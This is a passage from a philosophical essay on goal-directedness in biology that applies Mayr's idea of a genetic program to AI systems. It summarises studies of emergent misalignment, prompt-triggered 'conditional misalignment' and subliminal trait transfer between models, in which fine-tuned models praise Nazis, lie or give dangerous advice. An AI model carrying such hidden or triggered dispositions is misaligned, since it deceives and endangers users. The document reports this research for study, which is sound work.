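| Distributed program | Yes, the embryo's contents | Not without a representation of the larva | Only with a narrow definition of "program" | Yes | Supports its location, not its claim to be a program |
| Selection-based | No | Yes, through history | Yes | Yes | Leaves it untouched |
| Behavioral (Nagel) | No | Not uniquely | Doubtful | No | Leaves it untouched |
| Field (McShea) | Yes, for individual cells | No | Only by degree | No | Some support |
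| Organizational | Yes | No, the goal is the present organization | Yes | Only if it adds a history | Some support |

Selection-based accounts of end-directedness do not need a genetic program because, as Oyama argued, it makes no difference to selection how offspring come to resemble their parents. Nagel's account does not need one either, because he made no claim about what is inside the embryo.

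Oyama, Keller and Moss give the field and organizational accounts limited support. All three stressed that a gene's effect depends on the state of the cell and its surroundings, and both accounts start from this kind of dependence. But a part can depend on its surroundings in a system with no goals, as a raindrop's path depends on the wind. The critics gave good reasons to look beyond the genome for an embryo's end, but they did not show that embryos have ends.

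Combining these accounts seems more promising than relying on any one of them, although it means giving up Mayr's hope that one thing in the egg would explain everything. Selection can specify the larva as the end, Nagel's criteria can show how robustly the embryo reaches it, and experiments on Nodal and related molecules can identify the causes.

### Goals in a nervous system

An embryo's development and an animal's behavior may be directed at ends in different ways. Mayr explained both in terms of programs, though he reserved the word "purposive" for behavior in which an animal has a goal in mind. Okasha's proposal about inner representations is much easier to defend for behavior than for development. A salmon can be heading for a stream that no longer exists because its brain can still represent that stream.

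Experiments can help distinguish a represented goal from a habit. In one that the psychologist Anthony Dickinson considered, rats learn to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then makes the food unattractive to them. A rat that keeps pressing is acting from habit, while one that stops is sensitive to the food's current value. Dickinson also required that the animal be able to learn when a different action starts to produce the food. He argued that rats meet both conditions, though Okasha thinks the second demands too much.

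Impressive behavior is not enough to show that an animal has beliefs and desires. Experiments suggest that *Portia* spiders, which make detours around obstacles when hunting, follow a simple rule about which way to turn, based on the horizontal lines they can see. They appear to plan the route in advance, since they lose sight of their prey along the way. By contrast, scrub jays that store food delay hiding it while other birds are watching, and some researchers argue that only beliefs and desires explain their whole pattern of behavior.

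Driesch's embryo shows nothing like the rat's sensitivity to the value of a result. It makes a larva whether or not the larva could survive in a laboratory dish. Mayr's somatic programs therefore apply better to the brain than to the embryo. If a rat's nervous system represents food and uses that representation to control its movements, the goal has a physical basis in the rat, whether or not the genome ever contained it. Genes and experience both help to build the nervous system, but neither has to contain a description of the lever.

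The nesting turtle falls somewhere between these cases. She has a brain, so she could represent the beach or even the nest, but she could also be following a series of simple responses, as the spider does. Biologists could not tell which from her DNA sequence, and would have to disturb her behavior and see what she does next.

### Literal truth, useful fiction and the word "teleonomy"

Okasha separates three contexts in which biologists attribute goals, and he thinks the attributions have a different status in each. The first is the debate about goal-directed processes in general, which includes the work of Mayr and Nagel and the case of Driesch's embryo. The second is the study of whether animals act on mental representations of goals. The third is evolutionary biology, where researchers often write as if organisms were rational agents, saying for instance that a mother rat kills malformed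 pups because she does not want to waste resources on them.

Okasha is most skeptical about the general debate about goal-directedness. Development, temperature control, migration and the writing of an article have little in common except that each tends to reach an end despite disturbances, and we learn nothing about how the others work by understanding one of them. People also tend from an early age to see purposes where there are none. We may group these processes together because they all remind us of someone trying to do something. Okasha concludes that goal-directed processes form a real category only if they share an internal feature, such as a representation of the end.

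If Okasha is right, it may not be literally true that the half embryo has a larva as its goal. But as Driesch observed, it still makes a whole larva where a mosaic embryo would make half of one, and biologists can investigate why without deciding what to call it. Okasha's conclusion also depends on the assumption that a real category needs a common mechanism, which Nagel would have denied.

Okasha is more confident about animal minds. He thinks some animals probably do have goals in the literal sense, given how much their brains resemble ours, but that attributing goals to animals is in other cases anthropomorphism. The evolutionary way of talking is not literally true, since the mother rat need not know anything about resources, but he considers it useful. It presupposes that an organism's traits all serve one overall end, its survival and reproduction, which is usually close to the truth.

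It also helps to show when that unity fails, and a biologist would be wrong to look for one purpose behind everything an animal does. The liver fluke *Dicrocoelium dendriticum* makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass every evening and clamp itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. This serves the fluke, which needs to get into a sheep, while the ant's foraging still serves the ant. In some fruit flies, genes on a male's X chromosome destroy the sperm that carry a Y, which benefits the chromosome but harms the fly.

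The word "teleonomy" has had trouble partly because biologists used it in several of these contexts at once. Pittendrigh introduced it for end-directedness, and Mayr tied it to programs. George Williams then used it in 1966 for the study of what traits are for, while Monod used it for a purpose or project that he thought all living things share. Mayr complained that Monod's version was hard to distinguish from adaptation. The word went out of fashion after the 1970s, once biologists no longer had to defend the study of adaptation against suspicions of vitalism. Philosophers had also begun to argue that selection-based explanations are a respectable kind of teleology, so there was less need for a substitute for that word.

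Interest has recently revived, notably through a Linnean Society conference on "Evolution 'on Purpose'" organized by Peter Corning and Dick Vane-Wright. Corning uses "teleonomy" for the evolved purposiveness of organisms, and argues that their pursuit of ends influences how they evolve. This influence may well be important, but biologists can already discuss it as behavior, flexible development or changes to habitats, and it is not obvious what the word "teleonomy" adds.

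"Teleonomy" could still be useful as a name for the thing to be explained, leaving "teleology" for a kind of explanation. That is close to what Pittendrigh wanted, and it would allow a biologist to call Driesch's half embryo teleonomic before anyone knew the cause. But biologists would first have to agree on which processes the word covers, and so far they have not.

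## Weights, training and setting in AI systems

Mayr first counted programmed computers among the things that can act purposefully, but later decided that artifacts are "only analogs" of such things. The computers he knew ran programs that people had written line by line. People also write the software that trains a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, but nobody writes the millions or billions of numbers that determine the model's answers. It is less obvious what its program would be, or whether it has one in Mayr's sense.

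Researchers can copy a language model exactly, change one part and leave the rest alone, which is seldom possible with an embryo. Most researchers who ran such experiments were not thinking about genetic programs. Unless a named researcher draws the comparison, the parallels with eggs and genomes are inferences from the biology that the AI experiments do not test.

### How a language model is trained and run

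A language model is a neural network that receives text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its weights, the adjustable numbers in the network, start out random. During training, a computer runs the network on a large amount of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest such models, has 0.6 billion weights, and *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) reports that the model's developers trained it on about 36 trillion tokens. Developers usually then train a model on examples of good answers, or reward it for giving them, until it behaves like a helpful assistant. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples.

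To run the model, a computer calculates a score *z<sub>v</sub>* for each token *v* and turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*(*v*) = exp(*z<sub>v</sub>*/*τ*) / Σ<sub>*w*</sub> exp(*z<sub>w</sub>*/*τ*)

The sum runs over all tokens *w*, and *τ* is a setting called the temperature. If the only two possible tokens score 2 and 0, the higher-scoring one has a probability of 0.88 at a temperature of 1 and 0.98 at a temperature of 0.5. The computer draws a token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation, so the same weights can give different answers to the same question. The text usually begins with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from whoever deploys the model. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its instructions, memory and tools.

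### Two processes that could count as development

Anyone who looks for the program in an AI system has to say whether it is supposed to direct training or a run of the trained model. Training turns random weights into weights that produce fluent text, which takes weeks or months for a large model. A run turns a prompt into an answer or, if the model works as an agent with tools, a long series of actions. A run may take only seconds and normally leaves the weights unchanged.

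Mayr's example of a displaying turkey suggests one way to compare AI systems with organisms. Trained weights, like the somatic program in the bird's nervous system, result from an earlier process and then work without it. If the comparison holds, training corresponds to development, and the training setup corresponds to the genetic program. The setup includes the data, the objective that determines which outputs count as better, the method of adjusting the weights, the starting weights and any training environments.

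Mayr required a program to be material, to exist before the process it directs and to contain the goal of that process.

| Candidate | Material | Exists before training | Exists before a run | Contains a goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Only the starting weights | Yes | Unclear |
| Training setup | Yes | Yes | Yes, but it has finished its work | It states what training rewards |
| Run-time setting | Yes | Not usually | Yes | Often, in plain words |

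Like the egg, an AI system easily meets the condition that something material exist beforehand. A file of weights and a prompt in a computer's memory are both as material as a strand of DNA. The goal is again the difficult condition, and the prompt is the best candidate for meeting it. A user's request to book the cheapest flight to Lisbon describes an end before the agent acts, and no one has found such a description in a turtle's DNA. Mayr also insisted that a program is a set of instructions and not a description of a situation, and the request meets that condition too.

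A prompt can describe a flight only to a network that can use English. If the network had random weights instead of trained ones, the same words would produce gibberish. Susan Oyama's argument that a cause's effect depends on the state of the thing it acts on therefore applies to prompts as much as to genes.

Nicholson's paradox is that an embryo's program would have to produce the machinery that runs it. This problem doesn't arise when a neural network runs, because the weights do not build the computer, or during training, because engineers already have the machines ready. Mitchell and Cheney regard this as a crucial difference between neural networks and embryos.

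### Fitting the wiring of a brain into a genome

Some neuroscientists have compared genomes with neural networks in more detail. In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) argued that animals are born with highly structured brain connections, which let them learn very quickly, and that most of their behavior does not result from clever learning. The wiring is far too complex for the genome to list, so the genome must hold it in compressed form, a constraint Zador called the genomic bottleneck.

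Shuvaev and colleagues turned the idea of a genomic bottleneck into an algorithm in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024). A small artificial genome encodes the weights of a larger network, with some loss of detail. An inner loop of adjustments corresponds to learning in an animal's lifetime, and an outer loop to evolution. They found that the bottleneck favors simple circuits that the network can reuse and adapt. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes two versions of such an algorithm. In one, a small network computes each weight of the larger network exactly, and in the other it gives a range of likely values, from which the computer draws the weight at random.

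*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) later compared weights produced by a small generating network with weights from ordinary training. The generated weights worked equally well on both tasks and were far more compressible. This supports the view that something small can reliably produce a working circuit without listing its connections. It gives less support to Mayr's blueprint, since the small network contains a rule for producing weights but no description of the resulting behavior.

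In this research, the weights correspond to a brain's wiring, and the genome is something smaller that produces them, just as an animal's genome is much smaller than a full description of its brain. A language model's training setup doesn't fit that description, because the data are vastly larger than the network they shape. Qwen3-0.6B's developers, for example, used about 60,000 tokens of text for every weight. If a language model has a bottleneck, it is the weights, because training compresses some of the text's content into them. In that respect, training resembles evolution, the weights resemble a genome, and running the model resembles development.

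The weights can thus reasonably be compared with both a body and a genome. Hintze has built small language models that work each way.

### Inheriting a string or inheriting the weights

Hintze wanted to know whether a language model can reproduce and evolve. In one arrangement, the genome is 1,791 characters of computer code. Software that Hintze calls the box runs the code, which creates a network of 1,185,409 weights and trains it to produce this same code when given the prompt "Let there be life!" The box then draws a string from the trained network, one character at a time, and that string becomes the next network's genome. Errors in drawing the characters are the mutations.

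Over three generations, 14 or 15 of every 20 offspring strings were exact copies. All the others had fatal errors, such as a misspelled file name that left the box unable to find the new network. When Hintze added comments that the computer copies but never executes, harmless mutations became possible. In one lineage, the word "ever" turned into "evs.", and all 20 of the mutant's offspring inherited the misspelling.

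This string is probably the closest thing to a genetic program as Mayr described it. It exists before training begins and consists of literal instructions. It also contains a complete description of the goal, because training is supposed to end with a network that produces the string. But the blueprint condition is easy to meet here only because the network has to do nothing except repeat the blueprint. Hintze notes that the string specifies how to learn the network's weights, which it does not list, and that it depends on the box to run its code, much as a virus depends on its host.

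In another experiment, Hintze wrote 100 facts into a string as questions and answers. A network trained only to reproduce the string copied all 100 lines but could not answer any of the questions when they were asked separately. It answered all of them only after it had also been trained on each question by itself. A network can therefore store a sentence perfectly without being able to use it, so finding a description of a goal in the weights would not by itself show that the description directs what the model does.

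In his other arrangement, the weights are the genome. The network still produces a string of code, but the code copies the weights with small random changes. The offspring inherits the changed weights and produces its own string. An error in the parent's string may affect how the parent makes its offspring, but the offspring doesn't inherit the string, just as a turtle doesn't inherit a scar on her mother's flipper.

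Hintze selected these networks for their skill at a simple game, in which part of the string controls a player that must catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. He ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. The players handled half of the blocks correctly at the start, and those of the surviving networks improved to an average of only 57 to 60 percent. Many populations died out as damage to the copying code accumulated. Another 12 survived, but two stray characters had disabled the line of code that changes the weights, so the copies became exact and evolution stopped. A lineage that inherited a string had reached perfect play in 107 steps, but its mutations fell mostly on the part of the string that controlled the player. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether strings or weights make better genomes.

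A network's weights can be either the body or the genome, depending on what the next generation inherits. Ordinary language models do not reproduce, so the question of whether their weights are really a genome may have no answer. It is more useful to ask what the weights contribute to training and to a run.

### What exact copying shows

Anyone with a suitable computer can copy a file of trained weights exactly and run it. The weights, a prompt and a computer are enough to produce the model's behavior, without any of the training data. Trained weights therefore pass Nicholson's test of moving a program to another machine far better than carp DNA did in a goldfish egg, and this is the best reason to regard them as a program.

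The fact that weights can be copied exactly doesn't show that they contain a goal. A computer can also copy a photograph exactly, and a photograph has no goal. Exact copying preserves whatever the original had, including any goals, but doesn't reveal what that was.

Copying a model's behavior is much harder than copying its weights. Hintze took a network with the same structure as Qwen3-0.6B but random weights, and trained it to match the original's predictions on text the original had written. After two billion tokens, the new network had recovered only about a third of the original's advantage over chance on a set of standard tests. The weights evidently hold much that doesn't appear in even a large sample of the model's writing, which is a reason to be careful about inferring a model's goals from its output.

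### Narrow training with broad effects

Changing only a model's training data can alter its behavior in ways that none of the new examples describe. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write insecure computer code without warning the user. Afterward it also praised Nazis, lied about factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment, and other researchers have found it in other models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 percent.

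Lenny Moss's distinction also applies to the insecure code. The defective cystic fibrosis gene predicts thick mucus but doesn't contain a plan for it. Similarly, training a model on the insecure code predicts that it will praise Nazis, although the code doesn't mention them or contain instructions for being malicious. In both cases, the result depends on what the gene or the code acts on.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested how much the result depends on the model before fine-tuning. They recorded the network's internal activity on each test question and measured its distance from the average activity on the fine-tuning examples. The fine-tuned model tended to give more harmful answers to questions that were closer to the examples. Across 12 combinations of model and data, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73,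 where −1 would mean that distance predicted the order perfectly. For the models before fine-tuning, it was only −0.07.

These figures overstate how tight the relation is for any one question, because the researchers averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions. Another AI model did the scoring and agreed only moderately with human judges. But the researchers also rewrote bad advice as computer code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same. Misalignment fell by 52.5 percent on average, so the form of the examples matters as well as what they recommend.

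Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to separate the contributions of the model, the data and the training method. A model's internal activity before fine-tuning predicted 20 to 50 percent of the variation across questions in its scores after fine-tuning. Different sets of examples produced different patterns in the same model, so the data mattered too. Changing the schedule by which training adjusts the weights made little difference in the one case they tested.

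Fine-tuning models on people's answers to chemistry questions from a public website also caused misalignment. Answers that readers had voted down caused more of it than those they had voted up, but even the best answers caused some. Some of the effect may therefore come from fine-tuning itself, which can weaken a model's earlier safety training, rather than from anything malicious in the examples.

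### Looking for malice inside the model

Other researchers had reported that different misaligned models share a direction in their internal activity, a pattern of change that makes harmful answers more or less likely. Li and colleagues found that this direction varied with the form of the training data, which is a reason to doubt that it is the stored goal Mayr's account requires. When they took the direction from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice, the second model became more misaligned instead of less.

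Directions of this kind can still have strong effects. The researchers who fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B took a direction associated with honesty from the original model and added it to the activity of the misaligned one, without changing any weights. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 40.7 percent to 24.2 or 20.8 percent, depending on the method. The direction resembles the gene *eyeless*, which can start an eye on a fly's leg although it contains no description of an eye. A direction inside a model may likewise switch a kind of behavior on or off without describing a goal.

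These experiments measured answers to questions, so none of them shows that the models acquired malicious goals. A harmful answer might be only a habit of speech. A test like Anthony Dickinson's for rats would change the outcomes of a model's actions and record whether the actions change.

### The same weights with different prompts

A model's conduct can also change a great deal while its weights stay the same. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two OpenAI models on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers. When they asked the models general questions, almost none of the answers were misaligned. They then asked the same questions with a system prompt telling the model to write its answer as a Python string.

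| Model | Insecure code in the mixture | Misaligned answers, no system prompt | Misaligned answers, Python format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

The request for Python does not mention harm, so it can't specify the harmful conduct. But the weights do not regularly produce that conduct without the request. The prompt acts rather like lactose on the lac operon, where the sugar triggers a response without specifying it. In another experiment, the group trained GPT-4o on recipes, one in five of which was a fish dish with a poisonous ingredient. The model then gave misaligned answers to 8.7 percent of messages from a user bored on a fishing trip, and to none from a user bored on a road trip.

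A defender of Mayr could call such weights an open program, but no experiment of this kind could count against that reply, which was also its weakness in the case of rats and their mothers.

The reason given for a request affects what a model learns from it. Betley and colleagues also trained models on insecure code that users requested for teaching a class, and found no broad misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues later found such misalignment in GPT-4.1 when the test questions contained phrases like those in the training requests. The harmless explanation had apparently limited the misalignment to certain contexts rather than removing it.

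### A preference passed on through numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that one model can pass a trait to another through seemingly unrelated data, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Experimenters give a teacher model a system prompt saying that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything but numbers, fine-tune a student model on the rest, and ask the student about its favorite animal. The student may name cats much more often than before.

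The teacher and the student can start out as copies of the same model, differing only in the teacher's prompt. An instruction in the teacher's run-time setting then affects the data later used to train the student, and this training turns the instruction into a lasting disposition in the student's weights. The three candidates for the program's role (weights, training and setting) are therefore not entirely separate.

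Cloud and colleagues did not see the effect when the teacher and the student came from different starting models. They gave a mathematical reason, which applies to a teacher whose weights differ slightly from the student's. In a simplified version, let *δ* be the list of differences between the teacher's weights and the student's, and let *J* be the table that shows how much each output changes when each weight changes. For a given input, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *Jδ*. A small step of training that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by

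Δ = *ηJ*<sup>T</sup>*Jδ*,

where *η* is the size of the step and *J*<sup>T</sup> is *J* with its rows and columns exchanged. The product

*δ* · Δ = *η*|*Jδ*|²

measures whether the student's weights have moved toward the teacher's, and it can't be negative. Even training on numbers therefore moves the student toward the teacher, or at least not away from it. If the two models had started from unrelated weights, *Jδ* would no longer describe the difference between their outputs. The argument does not guarantee that any particular trait will pass, since the student may come closer to the teacher in other respects.

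This is a clear example of Oyama's point about information. Training on the lists of numbers gives a student model a preference for cats only if the student has suitable starting weights. The same data do not have the same effect on every network, just as carp DNA does not produce a carp's backbone in every egg.

Nief and colleagues dispute how robust the effect is. They used LoRA, a common method of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and adds a correction to them:

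*W* = *W*<sub>0</sub> + (*α*/*r*)*BA*

Here *W*<sub>0</sub> is a table of original weights, *A* and *B* are much smaller tables that training adjusts, *α* controls the size of the correction, and *r*, the rank, limits how complicated the correction can be. For a 4,000 by 4,000 table of weights, a correction of rank 8 needs 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million. In a Qwen model, the preference for cats passed most strongly at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64. Both effects disappeared when the researchers adjusted all the weights directly.

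The effect also depended on the system prompt. One student model was trained on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, under a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. With the same prompt, 97.9 percent of its answers about animals mentioned wolves. When the prompt called it Qwen, only 0.9 percent did, compared with 8.9 percent before training. Whether a student acquires and displays the trait therefore depends on the training method and the later setting, as well as on shared starting weights.

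It is less certain whether subliminal learning is only an artifact of LoRA. Cloud and colleagues found it most reliably in OpenAI's models, but Nief and colleagues could not test their explanation on those models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning works. The trait passed on may also be less specific than a preference for one animal. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that student models also pick up related traits, and that these become more distinct from one another as training continues.

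### One model in two harnesses

The harness can make a very large difference to what a model achieves. ARC-AGI-3 is a test of unfamiliar games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported the model's results in two harnesses. The standard one carries forward only the notes the model writes for itself. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses features designed by OpenAI to keep the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and to condense long conversations.

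The best scores were 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter. The two runs used different settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts, so comparing scores at the same setting is fairer.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
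| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar result for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when its reasoning was retained and its long conversations were condensed.

It makes little sense to ask what share of Astra's score is due to the model and what share to the harness. Changing the effort moved the score by as much as 45 points in the standard harness but by only about 3 in the other. Part of this difference arises because scores near 100 percent leave little room for improvement, but the effect of effort still depends on the harness. Richard Lewontin made the same point about flies, in which the effect of a mutation on the number of eye cells depends on the temperature.

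These results concern capability, not goals. Astra had to win the same games in both harnesses, and ARC Prize reports no difference in what the model was trying to do. The games' designers had set the goals, and neither harness told the model what they were. A choice between two harnesses has a causal specificity of at most 1 bit, however much it changes the score.

A harness may affect whether a model keeps to a goal. An agent that has worked out how to win a game must still have that plan a hundred moves later, and the harness determines which parts of its earlier reasoning are available. Persistence in Ernest Nagel's sense, the ability to keep to a course despite disturbances, can therefore depend on a part of the system that contains no goal.

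### The case for each candidate

The weights are the best candidate for explaining why two models behave differently in the same setting. They persist from one run to the next, and people can move them between machines. Emergent misalignment shows that changing them can alter a model's behavior across many subjects. But no one has yet shown that the weights contain a description of a goal, and a model with the same weights may act quite differently when a few words of the prompt change.

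The training setup explains how a model got its weights. It also avoids Marcel Weber's objection that a program needs a user with a purpose, because people write training objectives for a purpose. But training is over by the time the model runs, so it is more like what Mayr called an ultimate cause.

The training objective may also differ from any goal the trained model has. Larry Wright's plankton respond to light although light itself is not what benefits them, and a trained model could similarly respond to something that only correlated with reward during training. The insecure code experiment shows how far results can differ from the objective, since training rewarded the model only for predicting the next token of code.

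The run-time setting is the most plausible place to locate a goal, because a prompt can state one. Mayr would have had reason to prefer it, since a user who asks an agent to book a flight plays much the same role as the naval officer in his torpedo example. But a prompt may leave the goal unstated, as in ARC-AGI-3, and a fine-tuned model can give a harmful answer to a user who says only that he is bored.

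Dividing the role among the prompt, the weights, the harness and the training setup seems to fit the experiments best. When an agent books a flight, the prompt specifies the task, and the weights determine how the prompt leads to actions. The harness keeps the plan available from one step to the next, and the training setup explains why the weights respond to such requests at all. This division is more informative than saying that everything matters, because each part affects behavior in its own way and researchers can change one while holding the others fixed.

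This division may not suit every case. If an agent kept pursuing the same goal under many different prompts and in several harnesses, and found new routes when the old ones stopped working, the weights would be the natural place to look for that goal. If its goal changed whenever the prompt did, the prompt would be a better place to look.
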